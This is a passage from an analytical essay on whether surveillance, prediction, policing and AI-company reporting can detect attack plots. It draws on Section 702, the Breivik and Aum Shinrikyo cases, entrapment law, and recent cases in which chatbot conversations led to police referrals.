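The second programme, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, collected the content of emails and calls. Officials had to choose a particular foreigner abroad who was likely to communicate foreign intelligence before collecting messages linked to that person's email address, phone number or similar identifier. In its July 2014 report, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the programme had provided the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots in about 30 cases and supported existing investigations in about 20. The board counted well over 100 arrests.

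Targeted collection can expose someone nobody suspected, as it did in the subway plot. In September 2009 the NSA was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when an unknown person in the United States wrote to him, urgently asking for advice on making explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and began watching him. Within days it was following him to New York, where he planned to assemble bombs with associates. Zazi learned of the surveillance and went home, and the FBI arrested him on 19 September. Phone records collected in bulk later gave the FBI a number for one of his associates, but it already knew about that man.

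Zazi gave himself away by asking for advice, and Kempkey and colleagues expect plotters to avoid this kind of exposure by consulting AI systems.

Another case is less convincing. Surveillance of an extremist in Yemen led the FBI to Khalid Ouazzani in Kansas City and then to associates who had considered bombing the New York Stock Exchange. The board described the plot as at a very early stage in its January report and as abandoned in its July report. The men pleaded guilty to supporting or trying to support al-Qaeda, so finding them may have been worthwhile, but the surveillance may not have prevented a bombing.

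New America credited Section 702 with a role in only 4.4 per cent of its cases, or about ten people. The gap between the two reviews is smaller than it looks because about 40 of the cases the board examined involved only people and plots abroad, while New America studied people charged in the United States. The board's count is hard to check because most of the details are secret and the government supplied the examples.

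Targeted surveillance can still be large. By 2011 the government was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702, and in 2013 it targeted 89,138 people, who did not have to be suspected terrorists.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Existing court approvals remain valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A courier for al-Qaeda might well meet that standard, but applying for each order takes time and limits how many people officials can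 watch. Privacy advocates in Congress, including Senator Ron Wyden, have long sought a warrant requirement and won't support renewal without major changes.

The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). That indicates how much officials use the programme, but not how many attacks it prevents, because the briefing covers far more than terrorism.

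### Can software learn what a plotter looks like?

Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that pattern-based searches for terrorists would fail for lack of examples. Companies that look for credit card fraud can train their software on thousands of known cases a year, but terrorist attacks are few and vary in planning and execution. Even marketers, who have plenty of data about their customers, usually get a response from only a few per cent of the people they select. Mistaken terrorism investigations do more harm than wasted leaflets costing perhaps a dollar each, because they take up officers' time and intrude on innocent people's lives.

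Software could instead flag anyone whose behaviour is unusual, but Jonas and Harper thought this might do worse than searching at random. Unusual people are common in a free country, and a terrorist's daily life can look ordinary.

They also describe an experiment by Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint. Shortly after the 2001 attacks, he searched his records for people who might have ties to terrorism, using criteria that included ethnicity and religion. An early search produced 32,000 names. His eventual list of the 1,200 people he considered most dangerous included five of the hijackers. That is one in 240, a far higher share than in the general population, so the search did narrow the pool of suspects. But Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how, and his list still missed 14 of the 19 hijackers. The same search would probably have done worse against a future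 plot by people with a different background.

Supporters of prediction argue, with good reason, that software can work with few examples of whole plots if it learns to recognise parts of them, such as false identities or suspicious combinations of purchases, which also occur in other crimes. Agencies also have more material than they did in 2006. According to *Data, AI, and the Future of U.S. Counterterrorism*, the United States has gathered petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of relevant data over two decades, including records of attacks, captured documents and propaganda. Chatham House (2019), a British foreign-policy institute, says accurate prediction could reduce intrusion because investigators would monitor fewer people closely. It also warns that algorithms can be biased, may be vulnerable to adversaries and are limited by their data.

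Agencies can't estimate false positives from data about terrorists alone, however much they collect. Smith and colleagues could learn a good deal about preparation from 550 terrorist incidents, but those incidents don't show how many innocent people do similar things. To find that out, agencies would have to examine ordinary people's records.

AI systems can now read messages in context, which the software of 2006 could do only crudely. They might distinguish a novelist's research from a plan for an attack, or review the first list of suspects before a person sees it. In the example of 50 million adults, cutting the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.001 per cent, would leave about 500 innocent people flagged along with the 99 plotters. About one flagged person in six would then be a plotter. That might justify a discreet first check, but hardly an arrest. A second review helps less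 if it repeats the first one's mistakes, as both might by flagging an innocent chemist with extremist relatives.

Ordinary test scores can hide the problem. If researchers tested the original program on 100 plotters and 100 innocent people, it would probably flag no innocent people and look almost perfect. To show that AI has made population-wide searches practical, an agency would have to test the AI on a realistic population and publish both how many innocent people it flagged and how many plotters it missed.

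### Who bears the cost?

People disagree about whether collecting a record harms anyone if no official looks at it. Cook stressed that analysts had viewed the information of fewer than 0.0001 per cent of people in the phone programme, which would be under 300 people in a country of 300 million. The board's majority was more concerned about the power a government gains by holding a record of nearly everyone's contacts. Both views are reasonable, because rules on access protect people, but only while officials follow them. Brand acknowledged a few significant breaches, which she said appeared unintentional and which the government had reported to the supervising court.

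Surveillance burdens some communities much more than others. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board noted that people with frequent contacts abroad are more likely to have their messages collected under Section 702, even when they have done nothing wrong. A search that uses religion, like Asher's, concentrates suspicion further. Suppose 20,000 of the 50,000 innocent people flagged in the earlier example came from a minority of one million. Two per cent of that minority would be under suspicion, and an innocent member would be about 33 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent person outside it.

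Wider surveillance could also make detection worse. The public supplied 20 of the 68 first clues in the plots that Strom and colleagues studied, and people are less likely to call the police if they expect to become suspects themselves. In a hypothetical case where a surveillance programme exposed three extra plots but distrust prevented a quarter of those 20 tips, the police would discover two fewer plots overall. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. Rappler reported that the board saw a similar danger for journalism, warning that sources "may remain silent" for fear that officials could trace their calls.

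### Would restricting information be less intrusive?

People who defend open information on grounds of liberty may rely on detection to make up for the added danger. If detection requires watching everyone, this approach may protect the freedom to read but reduce everyone's privacy. Withholding a small amount of information could be the milder measure. If only 5,000 specialists need the details of a dangerous laboratory method, asking them to apply for access would inconvenience only them. Searching the whole population's records would expose 50 million people to scrutiny and put 50,000 innocent people under suspicion.

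Restricting information can require surveillance too. Somebody has to vet the specialists who receive it and keep a record of them, and stopping others from sharing it may mean monitoring what they publish or send. Restrictions can also delay vaccine research or prevent outsiders from finding mistakes. Officials may gradually restrict more information, and readers can't easily challenge a decision to withhold something they have never seen. Detection doesn't have to involve watching everyone, and following up a tip about one person intrudes on far fewer people than a general ban on publication does.

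The comparison favours restricting information when it is not yet public, few people need it, and an attacker could use it to do great harm with little preparation that others might notice. Some details of biological work may meet all three conditions. Bomb manuals met none of them by the 1990s. They were easy to get and had many legitimate readers, and a bomb-maker usually still had to buy materials. Trying to withdraw the manuals would have required a lot of surveillance and provided very little protection.

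## What happens after a warning arrives?

A purchase exposes a bomb-maker only if somebody follows it up. In December 2010 a Norwegian customs official sent PST, the country's police security service, a list of names that included Anders Behring Breivik. PST had not examined the list by 22 July 2011, when Breivik set off a bomb outside government offices in Oslo and killed eight people. He then killed 69 more in a gun attack on a political youth camp on the island of Utøya.

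### Seven months in a queue

The list came from Global Shield, an international customs project that monitored trade in explosives precursors for six months from November 2010. Its organisers wanted customs and police to work together, but only 12 of the 86 countries at the opening seminar sent police, according to the 22 July Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks (22. juli-kommisjonen, 2012). PST received an invitation to the project, but the official who handled it thought it was only for the seminar and filed it.

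| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2010 | A customs adviser tells PST about a Norwegian who has imported a watched product, and attaches a list of 41 people who have paid the same foreign seller, including Breivik |
| Same day | PST looks up the importer, finds nothing, and does not look up the 41 |
| 6 December | The adviser forwards a worry from the postal service about similar parcels, with advice from the civil protection directorate to inform the police |
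| 28 April 2011 | PST managers assign the matter to a weapons specialist, who is about to go on leave for ten weeks |
| 22 July | The documents are still waiting for him |

For nearly five months, PST could not decide who should handle the warning. The weapons proliferation section replied that it handled exports, not imports. Managers debated whether to spend time on products that anyone could legally buy. The specialist had said in February that he was interested, but he needed approval from his manager, who was waiting for a decision from his own superiors.

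Customs may not have been allowed to send the list. Norwegian law let customs officials pass on information when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a fairly serious offence. Read literally, this did not cover a warning about something that might happen later. The commission did not decide whether the adviser had broken this rule, but it wanted the law to allow such warnings.

### Would following it up have stopped him?

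Afterwards PST carried out the checks it had skipped. PST's *Evalueringsrapport* (2012) found that police registers mentioned 22 of the 41 people. Breivik was among the 22, for a few minor matters from years before and two legally held rifles. PST judged that nine others deserved a closer look more than he did, three of them because of recorded links to explosives. The list showed that Breivik had made a small payment, but not what he had bought.

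PST had no legal grounds to search Breivik's home. It could have asked him to talk voluntarily, but it doubted that this would have helped that winter, since he was living with his mother in Oslo and had not started making the bomb. Its rules also let it keep a name for only four months while it worked out whether the person was relevant. PST estimated that it would have deleted his name in early April 2011, before he moved to the farm where he built the bomb.

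22. juli-kommisjonen was less forgiving. It thought PST had only asked what its usual methods would have found. A more determined search of customs, postal and currency records would have revealed other purchases, which PST could have compared with his political writing online. PST had also not considered whether a visit might have put him off. The commission concluded that PST could have got onto his trail with better working methods and a broader focus, but that it had no basis for saying PST could and should have averted the attacks. A confidential US customs report went further, according to newsinenglish.no's *Attacks could have been prevented* (2011). It suggested that better coordination between Norway's police and customs could have prevented them.

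The commission's cautious answer fits the evidence best. The American report assumes that information shared in time would have pointed to Breivik, but PST's register checks suggest that at first it would not have. Still, PST overstates the difficulty when it says that investigating everyone on the list would have taken too many resources, since the list had only 41 people.

By May 2011 Breivik was at the farm, and PST accepts that contact with him there would have been more likely to expose him than earlier contact. The specialist's ten weeks of leave may therefore have mattered more than the five months of indecision before it. PST also acknowledges that it could have asked sellers to report suspicious customers, as the FBI did with Operation Tripwire, and that one of Breivik's purchases that May might then have led to a visit.

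After the attacks, PST did follow up with customers of the firms he had dealt with. It contacted 139 people, including 29 from the December list.

| Outcome of PST's follow-up | People |
|---|---|
| Contacted | 139 |
| Gave cause for concern | 12 |
| – suspected of buying chemicals that can be used in explosives | 2, one of whom was arrested |
| – interested in fireworks | 5 |
| – mentally unstable | 2 |
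| – drug production, ordinary business or a mixed picture | 3 |

This is one of the few real counts of what such leads produce. About one person in 12 gave cause for concern, and one in 139 ended up in custody. At the time, PST knew what kind of attacker it had missed. PST does not say that the person in custody was planning an attack.

Norway was probably not unusual. PST asked about Global Shield at the foreign services it considered most comparable. One knew of the project but had not taken part, and the others had not heard of it.

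### The afternoon of the attacks

Further warnings came on the day of the bombing. At about 15.20 a receptionist told a security guard that a van was badly parked outside the main government building. He found it on camera, zoomed in on the number plate and was about to ring the vehicle authority for the owner's name when the bomb exploded at 15.25.

Ten minutes later a witness rang the police. He had seen an armed man in uniform get into a grey van and drive away against the traffic, and he had written down the registration number. An officer rang him back at 15.56 and identified the vehicle. A national alert went out at 16.43, but it omitted the uniform, the pistol and the letters of the registration, and none of the relevant police districts picked it up. The first calls from Utøya came shortly before 17.30, almost two hours after the witness rang.

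The commission concluded that the authorities could have stopped Breivik sooner that day, and could have prevented the bombing by carrying out security measures they had already agreed on. One of these measures was to close the street past the building, as newsinenglish.no (2012) reported. A closed street protects people by keeping a van bomb at a distance, even if nobody has detected the attacker.

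### Aum Shinrikyo

Police in Japan had much stronger evidence against Aum Shinrikyo, the religious group that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands. The group had bought chemicals and equipment on an industrial scale for its buildings near Mount Fuji, but the clearest warnings came from its crimes and its neighbours.

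In November 1989 Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for the families of Aum members, disappeared from his Yokohama home with his wife and baby son. An Aum badge was found in the flat, but the police did not establish until 1995 that members of the group had murdered all three. In June 1994 Aum released sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. Detectives there focused on a local man who had raised the alarm and whose wife was among the victims.

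That July, people living near Aum's buildings complained of fumes. By November, police scientists had found sarin residue in soil from the area, and a newspaper published the finding on 1 January 1995. The group responded by destroying much of its stock and hiding evidence.

The police now had chemical evidence linking Aum to a weapon that had already killed people, but they did not raid the buildings for almost three more months. One reason was that no Japanese law specifically banned making sarin. Another was that each prefecture had its own police force. Three different forces were responsible for the missing family, the Matsumoto attack and the buildings near Mount Fuji, and the much larger Tokyo force had no case of its own. Aum was also a legally registered religion, and officials were wary of appearing to persecute a religion, which the Japanese state had done before the war.

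Tokyo's police got a case they could investigate on 28 February 1995, when Aum members kidnapped Kiyoshi Kariya, whose sister had fled the group, in the city. The police planned raids for 22 March. Aum expected a raid and attacked the subway with sarin on 20 March, hoping to disrupt the investigation. Parliament banned sarin that April and in 1996 made it easier for prefectural police to investigate outside their own areas.

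Norwegian officials could have checked their weak lead with little effort. Japanese police had a strong lead on Aum but were slow to find a legal and organisational way to use it. The Aum case also shows that acting slowly is risky once suspects know they are being watched, because they may attack sooner.

### When may the police step in?

Police who take a warning seriously still need legal grounds for an arrest. How early they have those grounds depends on what their country treats as a crime.

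In the United States, planning an attack is generally not enough by itself for a charge of attempt. Prosecutors must prove that the suspect intended the crime and took a "substantial step" towards it, meaning an act that goes beyond mere preparation and strongly supports the other evidence of intent. This step can come well before a weapon exists, as it did for Khalid Aldawsari, the student in Texas whose supplier reported him. Without the journal and lists of targets that agents found, his orders would have made a much weaker case.

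People who plot together can be charged with conspiracy once they agree on a crime, though some conspiracy laws also require one of them to do something to advance it. Someone who plans a crime alone can't be charged with conspiracy because they have made no agreement with anyone.

Britain lets police act sooner. Under the Terrorism Act 2006, anyone who intends to commit terrorism, or to help someone else commit it, is guilty if they do anything to prepare for it. The maximum sentence is life in prison. Prosecutors do not have to show which attack the person had in mind, but they must prove the intention, which is hard if the suspect has told nobody and written nothing down.

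A second British offence removes much of that difficulty because prosecutors don't have to prove a terrorist purpose. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, and since 2019 the offence has also covered viewing it online. The accused can plead a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research, and the courts have excluded everyday information such as train timetables. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

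American law on dangerous information targets people who teach it. Congress banned teaching weapon-making after the Oklahoma City bombing, but merely owning or reading a bomb manual does not break that ban. In 2020 a court sentenced Jarrett William Smith, a former soldier, to 30 months in prison for sharing bomb-making information online, including with an undercover FBI agent.

| Offence | What the person must do | What prosecutors must prove about their purpose |
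|---|---|---|
| US attempt | Take a substantial step towards the crime | Intent to commit it |
| US ban on teaching weapon-making | Pass on instructions | Intent that someone use them in a violent crime, or knowledge that the recipient plans to |
| British preparation of terrorist acts | Anything that prepares for terrorism | Intent to commit terrorism or help someone else to |
| British possession of useful information | Collect, possess or view it | No terrorist purpose, though a reasonable excuse is a defence |
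| Norwegian law in 2011, for a person acting alone | Acquire, make or keep weapons, explosives or special equipment for making them | Intent to commit a crime |

The British information offence lets police make arrests at the learning stage, when there is most time to prevent an attack. But it does so by restricting what people may read and keep, so arrests under it don't support the argument that information can stay open because attackers can be caught later.

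Norway debated how far to follow Britain. In 2011 its terrorism law covered people who agreed with others to carry out an attack, but not someone who planned one alone. The commission thought that an older law on acquiring weapons for a crime could probably have been used against Breivik if the police had discovered his plans. Parliament had left that law out of a new penal code because it expected such cases to be very rare. The commission wanted the law restored and extended to other dangerous materials.

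PST asked for much more. It proposed an offence, based largely on British law, that could cover any act of preparation. Prosecutors would have had to prove only that the circumstances gave good grounds to suspect a terrorist purpose, rather than prove that purpose beyond reasonable doubt. The commission objected that suspects would in effect have to prove their innocence, and that there was an obvious danger of wrongful convictions. It was willing, however, to punish specific acts, such as receiving terrorist training.

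In 2013 the Norwegian government proposed a ban on preparing terrorist acts that explicitly covered people acting alone (*New measures to combat terrorism and organized crime*, 2013). The US State Department's *Country Reports on Terrorism 2013* says Breivik's attacks prompted several changes to Norway's terrorism laws and emergency planning, many of which took effect in 2013.

The commission's objection applies to any attempt to arrest people sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police are watching 200 people, 20 of whom will attack if left alone. If they arrest on early signs, they catch 18 of the 20 along with 30 harmless people. If they wait for firmer evidence, they catch 14 and only three harmless people. Waiting spares 27 innocent people from arrest and allows four more attacks. A country might reasonably accept those wrongful arrests to prevent an epidemic, but not to prevent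 four acts of vandalism. (OpenAI faces a similar choice when it decides whether to tell the police about a user.)

Police can also stop short of an arrest and visit a suspect, ask a licensing official to review a permit, or keep watching. A visit requires less evidence than an arrest and does less harm to an innocent person. A guilty suspect also learns from it that the police are interested, which may deter them or, as with Aum, lead them to attack sooner.

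### Stings and entrapment

A sting, like those in START's collection, lets police collect stronger evidence without leaving the suspect free to find a real weapon. If the suspect tries to use a harmless weapon that an undercover officer supplied, prosecutors have both the substantial step and good evidence of intent.

Critics object that the police may create the crime. American law allows a defence of entrapment when government agents induce someone to commit a crime that the person was not already disposed to commit. Once a defendant properly raises entrapment, prosecutors must prove that the defendant was disposed to commit the crime before the agents approached. In Britain a judge can halt a prosecution if the police did more than offer an ordinary opportunity to break the law, although entrapment is not itself a defence.

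The objection is strong in the case of four men from Newburgh, New York, whom the FBI arrested in 2009 for planning to bomb synagogues and shoot down military aircraft. An informant had offered their leader $250,000 and supplied fake weapons. A jury convicted all four, and an appeals court upheld the verdicts. In 2023 the trial judge ordered the early release of three of them and said the FBI had orchestrated the conspiracy. It is hard to believe the men would have obtained a missile without the informant.

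Juries do not always side with the government. In April 2022 a federal jury acquitted two men accused of plotting to kidnap Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, after defence lawyers argued that informants and agents had driven the plan. The jury could not reach a verdict on two others, whom a second jury convicted that August. A sting is much better evidence of a prevented attack when the suspect was already looking for a weapon when it began than when the informant supplied the idea, the money and the weapon.

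### Who is left to follow up?

Watching a suspect until the evidence is good enough takes a lot of staff. 22. juli-kommisjonen noted that large investigations had forced PST to take people off serious preventive cases, but it blamed the failures of 22 July more on leadership, cooperation and attitudes than on a lack of resources. A later committee that reviewed PST for the Norwegian Government largely agreed about PST's leadership and working methods. PST was also unsure which section should deal with the list, and more staff would not have resolved that.

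In the United States, the dispute is about both staffing and priorities. *Failure to Protect*, a July 2026 report from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, claims that the Justice Department and FBI have lost more than 15,000 employees under President Trump. The report is partisan and presents the case of the committee's Democratic minority, led by Senator Gary Peters. Its subtitle accuses the administration of having "gutted, politicized, and weaponized" counter-terrorism.

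According to the body of the document, the headline number includes people who were reassigned and still work for the government. The Justice Department also employs prison guards, clerks and lawyers who have nothing to do with terrorism, so the total doesn't show how many investigators it has lost. The losses in its National Security Division, which handles terrorism and intelligence cases, are more relevant. That division lost nearly 38 per cent of its staff, according to a Reuters report that the document cites.

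The document also describes agents being moved to immigration work. In May 2025 the FBI told its offices to prioritise immigration enforcement, which affected 45 per cent of agents in the 25 largest offices. The next month, after American air strikes on Iran, it moved some of them back to counter-terrorism because it feared reprisals. According to figures from ICE, the immigration agency, an average of 1,294 people from other law enforcement bodies helped it each day over 26 days in August 2025. ICE counted someone who helped for ten minutes the same as someone who helped for ten hours, so the figure doesn't show how much working time other agencies lost.

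The Department of Homeland Security dissolved its office for countering weapons of mass destruction, and the FBI reportedly merged its directorate for such weapons into its Counterterrorism Division. The merger may not have reduced the number of specialists, but the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee document argues that no federal office now focuses on these threats within the United States.

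The administration defends its priorities in its May 2026 counter-terrorism strategy, where it promises "reality-based threat assessments" and accuses the Biden administration of politicising the system. The strategy's main targets include cartels and gangs, some of which the administration has designated as terrorist organisations, so by its definition some of the work that Peters's staff regard as a diversion is counter-terrorism. The administration has also asked Congress for 743 more FBI staff in the 2027 budget. These points answer the complaint about priorities better than the one about lost experience, because new recruits can't immediately replace people who have spent years on such cases.

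If having fewer agents means the FBI follows up fewer plots, attacks could rise even if the number of plotters doesn't. Staff totals can't show whether follow-up has declined. For that, the FBI would have to publish how many warnings it received, how long each one waited, and how many it closed without investigating.

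## Does asking an AI system for help make an attacker easier to catch?

Police who already struggle to follow up warnings now also get them from the companies that run AI chatbots. A plotter who consults a chatbot avoids human informants, but the developer of a hosted model can see the question. The publisher of a printed manual could not know what a reader meant to do with it.

More than half of the plots in START's collection were discovered because the plotters communicated their intentions. A chatbot company could also discover a plot this way, and it would do so at the learning stage, when police have the most time. A hosted model might then make up for some of the danger it adds. That depends on the company recognising the plot and telling someone, and on attackers continuing to use a service that reports them.

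### From a question to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles conversations about violence. Automated systems flag signs that a user is breaking the rules. These systems include classifiers (software that sorts text into categories), blocklists and tools that compare files with known harmful material. Trained staff then review the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or ask for a closer look.

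Staff investigate a small share of cases more deeply and rate the risk against set criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The company tells only the user about most bans, and the user can appeal.

A reviewer at OpenAI usually knows more about a person's purpose than a shopkeeper does, because people often tell a chatbot why they are asking. This helps with the base-rate problem, in which innocent people vastly outnumber plotters. But innocent people can still look like plotters when they write crime novels, study past attacks or say violent things in anger.

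Each step misses some attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 capable attackers consult a hosted model. The software flags 60 of them, reviewers take 40 seriously, the company reports 20, and the police stop 10. The model has then exposed a tenth of the attackers. In the earlier example where better information left fewer purchases to notice, it had to expose a third to make up the loss. Reporting all 40 would raise the share to a fifth if police still stopped half of those reported, but that would be too few.

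### Tumbler Ridge

Police allege that in February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, before taking her own life (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. The company's automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then banned it. They did not refer it to the police because they did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral required at the time.

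Requiring a threat to be imminent loses much of the advantage of noticing a plot early. The attack was eight months away, so even a reviewer who knew it was coming might have hesitated to call it imminent. But OpenAI had a reason to set a high threshold. It has hundreds of millions of users, and a low threshold could send police to the homes of many people who had done nothing.

OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referring accounts before it wrote the letter. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time, and mental-health and behavioural experts help judge difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it found the account today. The test is now imminent risk rather than imminent planning, so much still depends on how reviewers interpret "imminent".

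That assurance is hard to evaluate because OpenAI gave it after learning what the user had done. In a fairer test, reviewers would apply the new criteria to a batch of old flagged accounts without knowing what happened next. Police could look into every account if the criteria picked out this one and 50 others, but the criteria would be of little use if they picked out 50,000 others.

Closing the account also didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. The company promised to improve that system, periodically review the thresholds of its automated tools, and set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

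Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police would have received a warning that described no imminent plan, and they might have left it in a queue, as Norway's security service did with the list that included Breivik. The letter doesn't quote the conversations, so outsiders can't judge how strong the warning was. It also doesn't say whether ChatGPT gave the attacker any useful help. So the case is evidence about whether somebody acts on a trace in time, which is the fourth premise of the detection argument, but not about uplift.

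### Two arrests in 2026

On 18 October 2026, police in Sydney arrested a man who had allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he planned to shoot children at a childcare centre near his home. Interpol had flagged the conversations, according to *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* (Singh, 2026). Singh does not say how Interpol learned of them, though Anthropic may share users' data with the police in some emergencies.

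Police charged the man with using a phone or internet service to menace, harass or offend. Prosecutors told the court that he intended to start murdering people and that releasing him could be "catastrophic". His lawyer said "there was no weight behind" the words and described them as an outburst brought on by stress after the man had tried to use Claude to treat an ear infection. The man had no criminal record. The court kept him in custody for a mental-health assessment.

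The charge concerns what he wrote, and Singh mentions no weapon or purchase. The arrest may have prevented a massacre or followed an empty threat. Either way, the police had good reason to act quickly, because he had allegedly talked of carrying out the shooting "right now".

The Brazilian case appears to have involved more planning. On 19 June 2026 police in the state of Espírito Santo arrested a farmer they suspected of planning to kill his eight-year-old son to avoid paying child support, according to Diário do Nordeste's *ChatGPT* (2026). Jornal Pequeno's *Conversas com ChatGPT levam à prisão de pai suspeito* (2026) reported that investigators say he researched poisons and considered hiring a gunman. He had allegedly talked to ChatGPT over two months about killing his son and attacking police officers.

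OpenAI told the FBI about a man who had allegedly used ChatGPT to plan his son's murder, and the FBI told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Bahia Notícias' *Pai é preso após usar ChatGPT para planejar assassinato do próprio filho* reported that the man was arrested one day before he allegedly meant to act. If that is right, the warning passed through two governments and nearly came too late.

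The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection has some force, because a message can mean something quite different if it continues a story or answers a question from the chatbot. Experts cited in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) also questioned the limits of such evidence and wanted courts to look at whole conversations. The headline *ChatGPT spriječio ubojstvo dječaka (8), uzbuna stigla do FBI-ja* (Barić, 2026) credits ChatGPT with preventing the boy's murder, which treats the allegation as proven.

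Both men allegedly told a chatbot that they intended to kill someone. This kind of leakage is much easier to recognise than a technical question. Someone who asks about chemistry and never mentions hurting anyone is hard to tell apart from a student. Monitoring by AI companies is therefore likely to catch attackers who confide in a chatbot more often than discreet ones, who may also be the most capable.

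### How many warnings, and how many false alarms?

OpenAI wrote in October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or about two a day. It has hundreds of millions of users, so that is at most about one referral per million users. The company said the referrals were making "a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

OpenAI offered little evidence for this. Rijo notes that the post does not break down the total by country or type of threat, give the number of referrals that led to arrests, or include an earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI linked to two news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Stopping stalking is worthwhile, but people who worry about bomb manuals are worried about other kinds of crime. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals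 in Q3 2026* (2026), the post also does not give the number of accounts closed or chats ended.

OpenAI did not say how many referrals were false alarms. If the people it reported turned out like the customers whom Norway's security service contacted after Breivik's attacks, 200 referrals would include about 17 people who gave cause for concern and one or two who ended up in custody. OpenAI's referrals ought to include fewer false alarms, since reviewers have read the conversations, but nobody outside the company can check.

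OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It has not promised to include referrals by country. Even complete referral figures would leave out the attackers OpenAI missed, who must be counted to estimate *d*, the share of able attackers whom somebody stops. After an attack, OpenAI could check whether the attacker had used ChatGPT, as it did after Tumbler Ridge, and publish how many of these attackers it had flagged or reported beforehand.

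*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes several measures milder than reporting someone to the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

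Alerting a parent does an innocent teenager much less harm than sending the police, and the parent may know whether there is a gun in the house. Ending a chat is riskier, because it stops the AI system from helping but may also leave a reviewer with too little evidence to judge the conversation. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, recommends ways to intervene beyond refusing requests and closing accounts.

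### Does anyone have to report?

OpenAI presents its referrals as its own policy, not a legal duty, and its promises to Canada were voluntary. In July 2026 GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, wrote that there was no established channel for passing a warning like the one at Tumbler Ridge to the police, and that counter-terrorism authorities lacked a mature, standard legal framework for getting the data. The Brazilian arrest shows that a warning can still reach the police, but that one went through another country's police.

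In a March 2026 letter, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asked GAO, the auditor that had tested sellers of radioactive material, to examine how federal agencies work with technology companies to detect extremists' use of AI.

A legal duty to report, like the one European sellers of explosives precursors have, would make companies' reporting thresholds more alike, so an attacker could not simply pick the service that reported least. But if companies could be fined for failing to report and not for mistaken reports, they would tend to report too much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 referrals include 20 dangerous people, and a new law raises those figures to 2,000 and 30. Police would learn of ten more dangerous people and 1,790 more harmless ones. This suggests that a law would need to penalise careless reports as well as failures to report, or pay for the extra police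 work.

### Attackers who used chatbots

Until recently, such cases seemed very rare. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, once knew of only one case in which someone appeared to have discussed planning an attack with a chatbot, that of Jaswant Singh Chail. By December 2025, GNET (2025) had listed several more, including a foiled plot in Singapore and the Palm Springs bombing.

*Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in the Netherlands, examines twelve violent plots that involved AI chatbots. It concentrates on Europe and North America, where ICCT researchers have identified at least eleven terrorist or extremist plots involving generative AI since the start of 2025. It leaves out propaganda, a much more common use, to focus on whether AI helps with attacks themselves.

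In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that he used AI in the potential planning but have kept the details confidential, so it isn't publicly known whether a chatbot company tipped them off or officers found the conversations later. The difference matters because a chat log that police find only after an arrest helps to convict the suspect but didn't help them discover the plot.

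Some attackers used chatbots for a long time without anyone stopping them. A 16-year-old in Finland used ChatGPT for nearly four months to research a stabbing before he injured three classmates in May 2025, according to court records cited in SOFX's *Eight of ten AI chatbots assisted teen users planning violent attacks*. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a group aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025.

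Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit that works with technology companies and governments, keeps a wider list. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) counts more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI assisted with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. At least some of the people who used AI in these cases got past whatever monitoring there was.

None of these lists gives a detection rate. They cover people whose use of a chatbot became public, usually after an arrest or an attack. Someone who gave up after a chatbot refused to help would not appear, nor would an attacker whose devices the police never recovered. The lists also can't show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI, since a stabbing takes little instruction.

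### GAO's covert tests

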